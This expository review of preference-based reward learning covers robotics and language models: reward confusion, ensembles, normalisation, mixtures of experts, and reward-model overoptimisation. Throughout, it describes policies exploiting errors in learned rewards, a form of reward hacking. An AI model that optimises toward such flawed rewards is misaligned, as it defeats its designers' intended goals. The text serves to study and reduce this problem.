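### Ranking trajectories to expose the confusion

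Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tried to learn more from existing recordings. In three of their six gridworld tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful agents walk to the goal and stay there, so calm water predicts success. A reward model that learns to reward calm water will train the agent to stand still, even away from the goal.

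Their method, IMPEC, estimates which recorded trajectory would teach the reward model most and asks the labeller to place it in a ranked list. Finding a place among 30 trajectories takes about five comparisons, by repeatedly halving the list, and the result implies the answer to up to 30. The method and the ordinary baseline used the same number of labels, 300 or 600 depending on the task. The table gives average true returns over five runs:

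| Task | Baseline | IMPEC | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty grid | 12.9 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal position varies | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

The average improved on every task, but only one difference is clear. In a separate test with 25 runs each, IMPEC failed twice and the baseline six times (p = 0.082). Selecting informative pairs without building the ranking also failed six times, so active selection alone didn't explain the gain. One wrong answer can misplace a trajectory in the ranking and corrupt many of the implied labels. Chen and colleagues kept label noise low and acknowledge that the method may be sensitive to it.

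Extra data could achieve the same result here, but a lot of it was needed. With 900 comparisons, six times the number IMPEC started from before it began ranking, the baseline still failed in some runs. With 1,500, its results became about as consistent as IMPEC's. More data helped here, unlike in the red-cube result, because the gridworld recordings contained exceptions. Some agents stopped away from the goal, and larger samples included more of them. If 2% of comparisons break a correlation, 300 comparisons contain about six useful ones and 1,500 contain about 30. If no comparisons break it, collecting more of the same kind adds no useful ones.

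### Creating the missing comparisons

Instead of waiting for exceptions, a designer can make them. Moya and colleagues add ties, pairs that differ only in a distractor, and train the model to be indifferent between them. For the boxes, a tie would compare picking up a red box with picking up a blue one of the same size. If the model's rewards for the two differ by m, the loss is

−½[ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)]

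where σ is the logistic function. Its derivative is ½ tanh(m/2), which is zero when the model already treats the two alike. At m = 2, the loss is 1.13, compared with a minimum of 0.69, and the derivative is 0.38, so training pushes the two rewards together. The size of the boxes cancels out, which leaves only the weight on colour to change.

The model learns nothing from a tie it already gets right, so Moya and colleagues select the ties with the largest gaps or the largest predicted effect. In tests that included language models, this method needed fewer ties than random selection to reduce reliance on distractors by about the same amount. The designer still has to know the distractor in advance and be able to change it without changing anything important.

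*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) searches for informative situations without being told which features are distractors. It keeps a set of plausible reward functions and computes the best trajectory under each. It then changes the environment, for example by rearranging the objects on a table, until comparing two of these trajectories would reveal as much as possible about which reward function is right, and the labeller compares those two.

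In simulations, the correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a cluttered table and 0.906 for a delivery route. A method that kept the environment fixed levelled off at around 0.6. Choosing environments at random was usually worse than searching for them, although random trajectories in random environments did well on the delivery task. With 25 human participants, who answered six questions per task, the median correlations were:

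| Method | Tabletop | Delivery route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searched environments | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Fixed environment | 0.51 | 0.38 |

This is good evidence that varying the environment matters, and that choosing the variations works better than picking them at random. But Tung and colleagues assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of a few hand-picked features, such as how often the cup passes over a laptop. Their method only had to learn the weights, whereas a neural network that learns from raw measurements must also learn the features.

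A reward model may need to see an object moved, not just changes in the robot's behaviour, to distinguish the object from its location. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), several models had to learn a feature that depended on how close the robot was to a laptop. In an ambiguous scene that also contained a cup, corrections to the robot's movements did not let any model connect the feature to the laptop itself. All of them learned high values near where the laptop and cup had started.

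Papers on language models disagree in a similar way about whether to change the reward model's design or the data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal factors and tries to make the reward ignore the non-causal ones. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a regularisation term to discourage reliance on cues such as length. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes such architectural changes as inherently limited and recommends controlling the relevant factors while collecting the data.

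The evidence from robotics mostly supports that recommendation, but better trajectories can't make up for an input the reward model lacks. Suppose two feeding clips show exactly the same arm movements, but the food falls off the spoon in only one. A reward model that can't observe the food receives identical inputs for both clips and must give them the same reward, however many such pairs the labeller compares.

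## Model size, ensembles and output scaling

The choice of reward network matters most for behaviour that the dataset barely covers, because the reward there depends on how the network extrapolates.

### Larger networks

Tien and colleagues' standard reward model had two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units. When they tried larger networks, policies improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest dataset (52,326 comparisons). In Reacher with the same amount of data, performance first rose, then fell below that of the smallest network. With 780 comparisons, larger networks did worse.

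The result for small datasets looks like ordinary overfitting. Validation accuracy tended to fall along with the policies' performance, so a designer could have noticed the problem without training an agent.

Held-out comparisons would miss another problem. As the EPIC distances in the section on testing showed, the larger network was closer to the true reward on the preference data but further away on its policy's behaviour. Converting each distance D to a correlation, 1 − 2D², shows how serious the second error was:

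| Hidden layers | Distance, preference data | Correlation | Distance, policy's data | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128, 64 | 0.233 | 0.89 | 0.598 | 0.28 |
| 256, 256, 256 | 0.210 | 0.91 | 0.707 | 0.00 |

The larger network's output had no correlation with the true reward on the optimised policy's behaviour. A separate policy was trained on each network's output, so the right-hand figures probably describe different behaviour. The larger network may have done worse partly because its policy moved further from the data. The estimated distribution shift often grew with network size. Adding a fourth layer of 256 units to a three-layer network raised the shift from 22.2 to 88.9 in Reacher and from 4.7 to 9.9 in Feeding, although in one comparison of smaller networks it fell from 64.2 to 57.7.

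A network can also be too small. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, found that a reward model with layers of only 35 units could not fit the preferences adequately and led to poor policies. Policies also got worse when the model was trained for too few steps, which underfitted the data, or too many, which overfitted it.

### One network or five

McKinney and colleagues changed the number of networks instead of their size. In their "stay inside" environment, a wall with a two-cell gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. They ran reward learning with 20 random seeds, each time using 2,500 comparisons of 30-step segments. The reward came from either a single small network or the average of an ensemble of five. Each member trained on its own bootstrapped dataset, a random sample of the comparisons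 in which some appear several times and others not at all.

The ensemble made almost no difference to the samplers but a large difference to the relearners. With five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. With one network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

The samplers mostly stayed inside, so the labeller saw little of the outside half. A single network often gave some outside cell a falsely high reward, and the policy computed from the frozen reward then went there. The highest learned reward anywhere in the grid tended to be lower with the ensemble.

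A simple calculation shows why averaging can have such a large effect. The outside half has about 200 cells. Suppose their true reward is zero and the network's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. A typical cell is then wrong by about 1, but an optimiser looks for the highest reward, and the largest of 200 such errors averages about 2.7. Averaging five models with independent errors divides the standard deviation by √5, which cuts the largest error to about 1.2.

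If staying inside has a learned reward of 2, the chance that at least one outside cell scores higher is about 99% with one model and less than 0.1% with five models. A larger environment gives the optimiser more errors to choose from. With 20,000 cells, the largest error averages about 4.0 for one model and 1.8 for five.

The assumption of independent errors suits this gridworld unusually well. The network's input is the agent's position, given as a list of 400 numbers with a 1 for the current cell and 0 for the rest. Each cell therefore has its own weights in the first layer, and fitting the preferences gives no information about the weights of a cell that appears in no comparison. Such a cell's predicted reward depends heavily on its random starting weights, which differ between ensemble members.

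A network that receives joint angles and velocities uses the same weights for every state, so ensemble members trained on the same data are more likely to extrapolate in the same way. McKinney and colleagues used a single network in HalfCheetah, so their experiments don't show whether an ensemble would have prevented the failures. They also warn that design choices that help in small experiments may not help in larger ones.

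### Errors that all members share

Averaging only removes errors that differ between members. If each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of c, the variance of the average of n models is

c + (1 − c)/n

The second part shrinks as the ensemble grows, but the first does not. For the 200 cells, the largest error averages:

| Correlation between members | One model | Five models | Unlimited models |
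| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The ensemble members would probably share the feeding robot's error, because they would all learn from the same one-sided recordings. If five members overrate a position behind the head by 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, their average still overrates it by 10. Bootstrapping can't correct this, because it only resamples comparisons that are already in the dataset.

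Chen and colleagues' gridworld experiments suggest that training ensemble members from different random seeds often isn't enough to keep the ensemble from learning the wrong reward. The methods differed mainly in how often a run learned to reward the misleading feature, and this happened fairly often with every method except Chen and colleagues' own. If most members of an ensemble made that mistake, their average would too.

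*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained 5 or 20 reward models on the same dataset, varying only their initial weights, and found no benefit from using their average. This is consistent with the models sharing errors. But the policies were trained offline, which keeps them close to the recorded behavior, so the experiment could also have missed a benefit for policies that move further from it.

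### Using the disagreement

Disagreement among the ensemble's members can guide exploration as well as the choice of which pairs to label. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) train three reward models and add the standard deviation of their outputs to the average as an exploration bonus, with a weight that shrinks during training.

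Suppose all three models give a familiar state a reward of 2, but give an unfamiliar one 0, 1 and 5. Both states average 2, but the standard deviation for the unfamiliar state is about 2.2. A bonus of 0.5 times the standard deviation raises that state's total to 3.1, so the agent goes there. On a simulated sweeping task with 10,000 comparisons, adding the bonus to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 80% to 100%. On a door-unlocking task with 5,000 comparisons, the rate rose from 66% to 80%, though the five runs varied widely. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) also gives a positive bonus where its models disagree, and resets ensemble members during training.

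Such a bonus makes sense while labels are still arriving, because the agent's visits to uncertain states produce clips for the labeller. If a designer left it in a frozen reward, it would attract a relearner to the states where the reward is least reliable. Subtracting the same amount would lower the unfamiliar state's reward to 0.9 and favour the familiar one. Researchers have tried this with language models. Like averaging, it can't correct an error that all the members share, because they don't disagree and so nothing is subtracted.

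### Why the output needs a scale

Comparisons of equal-length segments don't determine the level of the reward, and if the answers are error-free, they don't determine its scale either. The scale can grow during training because, once a model ranks every pair correctly, doubling all its rewards lowers the loss further. For example, doubling the reward difference from 2 to 4 lowers the loss on a correctly ranked pair from 0.127 to 0.018. The scale of the finished reward therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

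When all episodes have the same length, the reward's level and scale don't affect which policy is best, but they do affect how easily an algorithm finds it. McKinney and colleagues normalise the reward partly to give a stable target to the critic, the network that estimates future returns. They also point out that settings such as the learning rate suit a particular reward scale.

The reward level can have a large effect on the critic. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward adds 100 to the value of a policy that runs forever. Hejna and Sadigh controlled this with a penalty on large implied rewards in a method that learns the critic's values directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Without the penalty, the method's score on one Hopper dataset fell from 73.6 to 10.4.

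Running normalisation subtracts a running estimate of the reward model's mean output, then divides by a running estimate of the standard deviation. In HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues used an exponential moving average, which gives recent outputs more weight so that the estimates keep up with changes in the reward model.

Another solution is to limit the reward model's output. Liang, Shu and colleagues pass it through the tanh function, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. This also limits how large a false reward can be, but if good behaviour scores 0.5, the agent can still learn to favour bad behaviour that is wrongly scored 1.

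Ensembles need one more step. Each member has its own arbitrary level and scale, so McKinney and colleagues normalise the members separately before averaging. Here two members rank three kinds of behaviour correctly, while a third has the order reversed and a much larger scale:

| | Flailing | Shuffling | Running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
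| Plain average | 13.3 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Average after normalising each member | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |

The third member dominates the plain average only because its numbers are bigger. Differences in reward level also distort the measured disagreement between members. Adding 10 to all of one member's rewards leaves its predicted preferences unchanged but makes the ensemble look much more uncertain.

The reward models in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gave nearly the same reward to different state-action pairs, which leaves the agent with little to learn from. Normalising the reward directly would widen the differences but also increase the uncertainty, so the paper normalises each ensemble member's output and then averages the outputs to balance these effects.

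### How normalisation can confound relearning

A relearning test is supposed to change the agent but keep the reward the same. In the HalfCheetah experiments, however, the samplers and relearners trained on differently normalised versions of the same learned reward. The samplers received rewards with a running mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. For the relearners, the network's raw output passed through VecNormalize, a Stable-Baselines3 tool that divides rewards by a running standard deviation of the discounted return and doesn't subtract a mean.

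The difference in normalisation could account for some of the gap between samplers and relearners. All the relearners used the same normalisation, so it is less likely to explain the main finding, that relearners did worse as the sampler's budget grew. A simple control would be to train new agents on the true reward with each normalisation method. If they did equally well, normalisation would probably not explain the gap.

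Any running normaliser also depends on the behaviour it has processed. Suppose the raw reward per step is 0 for flailing, 2 for shuffling and 6 for running:

| Source of the statistics | Flailing | Shuffling | Running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled agent (mean 5, standard deviation 1) | −5 | −3 | 1 |
| Beginner (mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.5) | −1 | 3 | 11 |

The order is the same in both rows. But if the robot could end the episode by falling, falling would be better than shuffling under the first version and worse under the second. HalfCheetah avoids this problem because its episodes have a fixed length.

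In the gridworld, McKinney and colleagues froze the normaliser before relearning, so its statistics couldn't drift. The scale of the rewards still mattered, because they computed a "soft-optimal" policy, which chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(value/0.1). If two actions differ in value by 0.1, this policy picks the better one 73% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by ten would raise that to 99.995%. Averaging several normalised members shrinks the output wherever they disagree, so the ensemble's policies may have been slightly more random than a single network's. The extra randomness would more likely have hurt the ensemble's performance than helped it, so the difference in scale is a poor explanation for the ensemble's success.

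### Weighting the moments of a trajectory

The usual reward model scores each step separately and gives every step in a segment equal weight. *Preference Transformer* instead scores each step using everything that came before it in the segment, then multiplies the score by a weight that depends on the whole segment. The weights add up to 1, and the model predicts preferences from the weighted sums. In a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, the weights peaked at moments such as turning towards the goal or flipping over.

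The paper used human labels and trained every policy offline. The table gives average scores for its model, a per-step network and an LSTM (an older kind of sequence model). Hejna and Sadigh later retuned the per-step network and trained it on random parts of the segments:

| Tasks | Per-step | Per-step, retuned | LSTM | *Preference Transformer* | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
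| Mazes | 20.2 | not tested | 24.3 | 49.3 | 58.8 |
| Hopper and Walker | 62.4 | 87.8 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 79.7 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Retuning the per-step network raised its score on one Hopper dataset from 11.6 to 70.2, although the standard deviation across runs was 35. Most of the sequence model's apparent advantage outside the mazes therefore came from comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline.

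The maze advantage is more convincing, and some tasks clearly need memory. With 300 human comparisons, *Preference Transformer* trained Hopper to do double backflips, which training with a per-step reward failed to produce. The robot's current position and speed don't show how many times it has rotated.

The weights also create a problem, because the agent trains on the unweighted scores. Suppose segment A has scores of 1, 1 and −1 with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and every score in segment B is 0. A's weighted sum is −0.6, so the model correctly predicts that the labeller prefers B. But A's unweighted sum is 1, so the agent prefers A. The reward can therefore fit the preferences well and still train the agent to do the wrong thing. Hejna and Sadigh also object that standard algorithms assume the reward depends only on the current state and action, which isn't true of a reward with memory.

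Every policy in these experiments was a relearner in the sense that it trained on a finished reward model. But the policies learned from recorded data and could not explore, so the experiments don't show whether a new agent acting in the environment would find behaviour that the sequence model scores too highly.

### Mixtures of experts

People also judge by different criteria, and a single model has to compromise between them. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines four "experts", each a separate part of a transformer with its own reward output. Another part of the network, the router, sets each expert's weight based on the whole trajectory. An extra loss term keeps the router from relying on one expert for everything.

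With preferences from 100 people on the locomotion and maze tasks and from ten on the robot-arm tasks, policies trained offline had these average scores:

| Tasks | Per-step network | One expert | Four experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locomotion | 60.7 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Mazes | 25.6 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm | 62.7 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

Additional experts also make the network larger, so size could explain part of the gain. But on locomotion, the advantage over one expert was negligible when the labels came from ten people and substantial when they came from 100, with the same total number of pairs. That supports the explanation that the experts help with differing criteria. The mixture was also less sensitive to wrong labels. After Yuan and colleagues flipped a further 30% of the answers, it kept 88% of its score, compared with 74% for one expert. On a door-opening task, however, four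 experts succeeded less often than one (74.7% of the time, compared with 80.8%).

The router receives the trajectory but not the labeller's identity, so the model makes the same prediction for two people who give opposite answers about the same pair. It can learn that people judge different kinds of trajectory differently, but not that one person values speed and another smoothness.

A mixture also lacks an ordinary ensemble's protection against one member's error. If one of five equally weighted members gives an unfamiliar trajectory a false reward of 10, that adds 2 to the average, but it adds 9 if a router gives that member a weight of 0.9. The router, like the experts, has to extrapolate on unfamiliar behaviour. Yuan and colleagues' offline experiments don't test a new agent that explores.

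### A prior reward plus a learned correction

A designer often knows something about the task before collecting any preferences. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, build this knowledge into the reward:

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a))

Cao and colleagues keep the prior reward r₀ fixed and use preferences to train only the correction r′. The prior can be a simple formula (such as minus the distance from the gripper to the object), a program written by a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations. The correction is the average of three networks with outputs between −1 and 1. If the prior's standard deviation is above 1, they divide the prior by it to keep the two parts on a similar scale.

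On a simulated button-pressing task with 10% of the labels wrong, the method succeeded 98.8% of the time with a formula as its prior and 16.0% of the time without a prior. With 15% wrong, the rates were 46.0% and 2.3%. Cao and colleagues also moved policies from simulation to a real robot arm. On the hardest of three tasks, picking up a block and carrying it to a target, their policies succeeded 95% of the time after 800,000 training steps, while PEBBLE's never succeeded.

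The prior could be especially useful off-distribution. An ordinary network may output almost anything where there are no comparisons, but here the reward stays within 1 of the prior. The same limit prevents the correction from fixing a large mistake. If the prior overrates a state by 3, the corrected reward still overrates it by at least 2.

A plausible prior can be misleading. For a walking task, GPT-5 wrote a reward that gave half the maximum to a robot standing still at the right height. Learning was slower with this prior than with one that only rewarded an upright posture. The correction can sometimes reverse a bad prior, because it receives the prior's value as an input. With the prior's sign reversed, the method still reached 100% success on the button-pressing task, but it learned a door-unlocking task more slowly than PEBBLE with no prior.

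Cao and colleagues took a reward network trained on demonstrations for the button task and fine-tuned it on preferences, but success stalled at 20%. Success reached 100% when they instead kept the same reward fixed and learned a correction to it. They attribute the failure of fine-tuning to the change from a squared-error loss on demonstrations to a cross-entropy loss on preferences, because the gradients of the two losses differ in size and direction. When the loss changed after 400,000 steps, the gradient shrank almost to zero and the reward model stopped learning.

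That measurement explains why the reward stopped improving, but not why the gradient vanished. The reward model may already have predicted the preferences correctly, which would make the gradient of the preference loss close to zero. In that case, the reward fitted the preferences and still trained a bad policy. If the predictions were wrong, the more likely cause is that the network had saturated, so that small changes in its weights no longer affected its output. Recording the accuracy on preferences just after the switch would help distinguish these explanations. If the predictions were right, the remedy would be more informative comparisons. If they were wrong, it would be a different initialisation or output scale.

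Cao and colleagues trained their policies alongside the reward models and did not train new agents on the frozen rewards. The robot-arm experiment transferred finished policies, so it doesn't test the rewards on their own either. A new agent trained on a frozen reward starts with clumsy behaviour, which comparisons collected later in the original training may barely cover. A good prior should help most with that behaviour.

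## Reward models for language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms used for robots, the prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, and the text so far is the current state. The prompt and the finished response form the trajectory. The labeller usually compares two complete responses to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each response a single score at the end.

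Because the reward model gives each response a single score, it doesn't have to divide credit among steps. The dynamics are also known, because adding a token to a text always has the same result. The scores are still ambiguous, however, because the labeller never compares responses to different prompts. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt, and 50 to the score of every response to another, doesn't change any of the model's predictions. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes the same ambiguity in rewards implied by a trained policy. The ambiguity does no harm in training, since the policy can't choose its prompt, but it makes scores for different prompts hard to compare.

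The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new output layer that produces one number. Unlike a robot's reward network that starts from random weights, it has already learned a lot about text before it is trained on comparisons.

### What should carry over from robotics

The main problem should also arise with language models, because training a policy will again favour responses that the reward model overrates. Coverage should matter too, since the theory isn't specific to robots and the four datasets that Pukdee and colleagues compared used written responses.

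The HalfCheetah result, in which new agents did worse as the sampler improved, may not carry over to language models. A language model's policy starts out writing fluent answers rather than acting randomly, and it is often the same model whose responses the labeller compared.

The results on network size may also differ for language models. A larger robot reward network mainly has more capacity to fit the data, while a larger pretrained model also represents text better. Deleting distractor inputs helped in Reacher, but it isn't possible here because length, tone and content are all part of the same text.

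### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when further training on the learned reward lowers the true reward. Most later work builds on the measurements that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses without errors, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs.

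They then optimised against each frozen reward model in two ways. Reinforcement learning changed the policy's weights. Best-of-n sampling left the policy unchanged, generated n responses and kept the one with the highest learned reward. They measured the distance from the starting policy by KL divergence, which for best-of-n is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The best of 1,000 responses has a KL divergence of about 5.9. With d = √KL, the true reward followed these curves:

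| Method | True reward gained |
| --- | --- |
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β ln d) |

α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 responses, and choosing from more than that makes the chosen response worse on average. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

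Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher true rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance. Training once on four times as much data improved the true reward substantially, but training four times on the same data didn't improve it. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstood optimisation equally well, whatever their size. This is more encouraging than the robotics results, in which models with similar accuracy led to very different policies.

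The usual safeguard is a penalty on KL divergence, which subtracts a multiple of ln(π/π₀) from the reward, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and starting policies give the response. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The true reward at a given KL divergence was no higher with it than without it, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

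If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, the true reward would rise half as much as the learned reward and would never fall. Since the true reward did fall, the reward model's errors must have some other form, such as a tendency to be largest for the unusual responses that optimisation finds.

### Larger policies

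Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence, and that the gap between learned and true reward was also nearly the same. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that, with reward models that write out their judgement, the effect of policy size depended on whether the reward model reasoned before answering. When it did, the policy with 8 billion parameters reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies peaked near the end of training. When the reward model answered directly, larger policies did better.

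These results may be compatible, because the 2026 peaks are measured in training steps and a larger policy may move further from its starting point with each step. Plotting the same runs against KL divergence from the starting point would show whether the larger policies also peaked closer to it. A stopping point chosen for a small policy could be much too late for a large one.

### How much optimisation the data can support

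Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that the average gain over the starting policy is at most

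σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where K is the KL divergence allowed. The second limit comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the best of that many random draws is only so far above average.

With p = 0.01, a hundredfold increase in comparisons, from 3,000 to 300,000, raises the limit from the data by 45%, from 2.9σ to 4.2σ. The formula also suggests that the KL budget can grow by about 2.3 units for each tenfold increase in comparisons. A larger budget gains nothing from the data and risks overoptimisation.

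To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest true reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

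A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the smallest model's results can't distinguish it from the predicted curve. The larger models' results fit the predicted curve better. With either curve, returns diminish steeply. The close fit is a little surprising, because the theory assumes that one response's reward gives no information about another's, while real reward models generalise between similar responses. The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it doesn't show the effect of more comparisons per prompt.

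### Explicit and implicit rewards

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained policy still implies a reward:

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the probability before training, and β is a fixed scale. An explicit reward model instead computes

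r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

where h is the list of numbers with which the network represents the prompt and response, and u is a list of learned weights called the reward head. Both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same loss.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the difference between them to individual tokens. Take a model with a vocabulary of four words, all equally likely at first, that learns from comparisons in which "Yes" beats "No". The network represents agreement by a positive number and disagreement by a negative one. After training, the rewards might be:

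| Response | In the training data | Representation | Explicit reward (u = 2) | Implicit reward (β = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Preferred | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.76 |
| No | Rejected | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.24 |
| Sure | No | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.24 |
| Nope | No | −0.9 | −1.8 | −0.24 |

The explicit model ranks "Sure" above "Nope" because all responses share the same reward head. In the implicit model, each word has its own output weights, and training changes only those for "Yes" and "No". "Sure" and "Nope" lose the same amount of probability, so the model can't rank them. Razin and colleagues prove that whenever responses are one token long and the representations stay fixed, accuracy on unseen tokens remains at 50%, however good the representations are.

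With longer responses, an implicit reward can do worse than chance. Probabilities must add up to one, so making "agree" more likely at some point in a sentence takes probability from the words a paraphrase might use instead. Training can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrased good response and, by the reverse process, raise the reward of a paraphrased bad one.

Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The training data preferred four hand-written expressions of agreement to four of disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrased responses, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%.

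They then trained both kinds on real preference data, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. "Rewording" in the table covers paraphrases and translations for the chat data, and a different set of mathematics responses for the mathematics data:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
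| | Rewording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Rewording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards generalised worse when the wording changed, but after training on chat they were ten points better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for that advantage open.

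They also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit model struggles because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model never managed to write one, but it recognised them on new networks with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%.

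Training a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't prevent overoptimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred such a policy's responses to those in the dataset. The win rate followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't remove overoptimisation. Smaller models relied more heavily on length.

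### Size and ensembles

Larger pretrained reward models have usually been better. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that validation loss falls predictably as the model or its training compute grows. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* by training policies on their reward models. Reward models with 160 million parameters consistently led to higher true rewards than those with 70 million, though both sizes are tiny by current standards.

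Ensembles are a common defence against overoptimisation, according to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). But averaging removes only the errors that members don't share, and members that start from the same pretrained network are likely to share many. Razin and colleagues' analysis of training helps explain why. If the representations stay fixed, a training step on one comparison changes the reward of any other response by an amount proportional to

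h(other response) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)]

Ensemble members with the same pretrained network have the same representation h, so each comparison pushes another response's reward in the same direction in all of them. If the network represents a confident falsehood much as it represents a correct answer, every comparison won by a correct answer will tend to raise the falsehood's reward in every member. Different random starting values for the reward head make the members disagree only where the comparisons provide no information.

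In practice, training usually changes the representations too, so the ensemble members can diverge, but they all start from the same pretrained network. Members built on separately pretrained networks should share fewer errors, though they would still share any that came from similar pretraining text or from the preference comparisons.

Wolf and colleagues found no significant gain from averaging the rewards of up to four models instead of using the latest one. Averaging the models' weights did about as well. Their ensemble was unusual because each member had learned from a different policy's responses, which should have made their errors more varied. With the larger reward models, both the average and the minimum of the members' rewards worked much better and came close to the best method they tested, training one model on all the data.

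### Repeating the cycle

That result comes from a study of iterated training, which resembles the robotics loop but has a few long rounds instead of many short ones. The reward stays fixed within each round.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters. A reward model of 7 billion parameters supplied the labels, for 1,000 instructions per round. They compared three ways of assembling the data for each new reward model. By the fourth round, the results were:

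| Data | Policies that supplied it | Comparisons | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest round only | 1 | 1,000 | Much better than after one round |
| Sample from every round | 4 | 1,000 | Slightly better again |
| Everything | 4 | 4,000 | Best |

In the table, including older policies produced a small improvement with the same number of comparisons (first two rows), while adding more data produced a larger one with the same mix of policies (last two rows). If Gao and colleagues' threshold of about 2,000 comparisons applies here, the size of the dataset may have mattered more than usual in this experiment.

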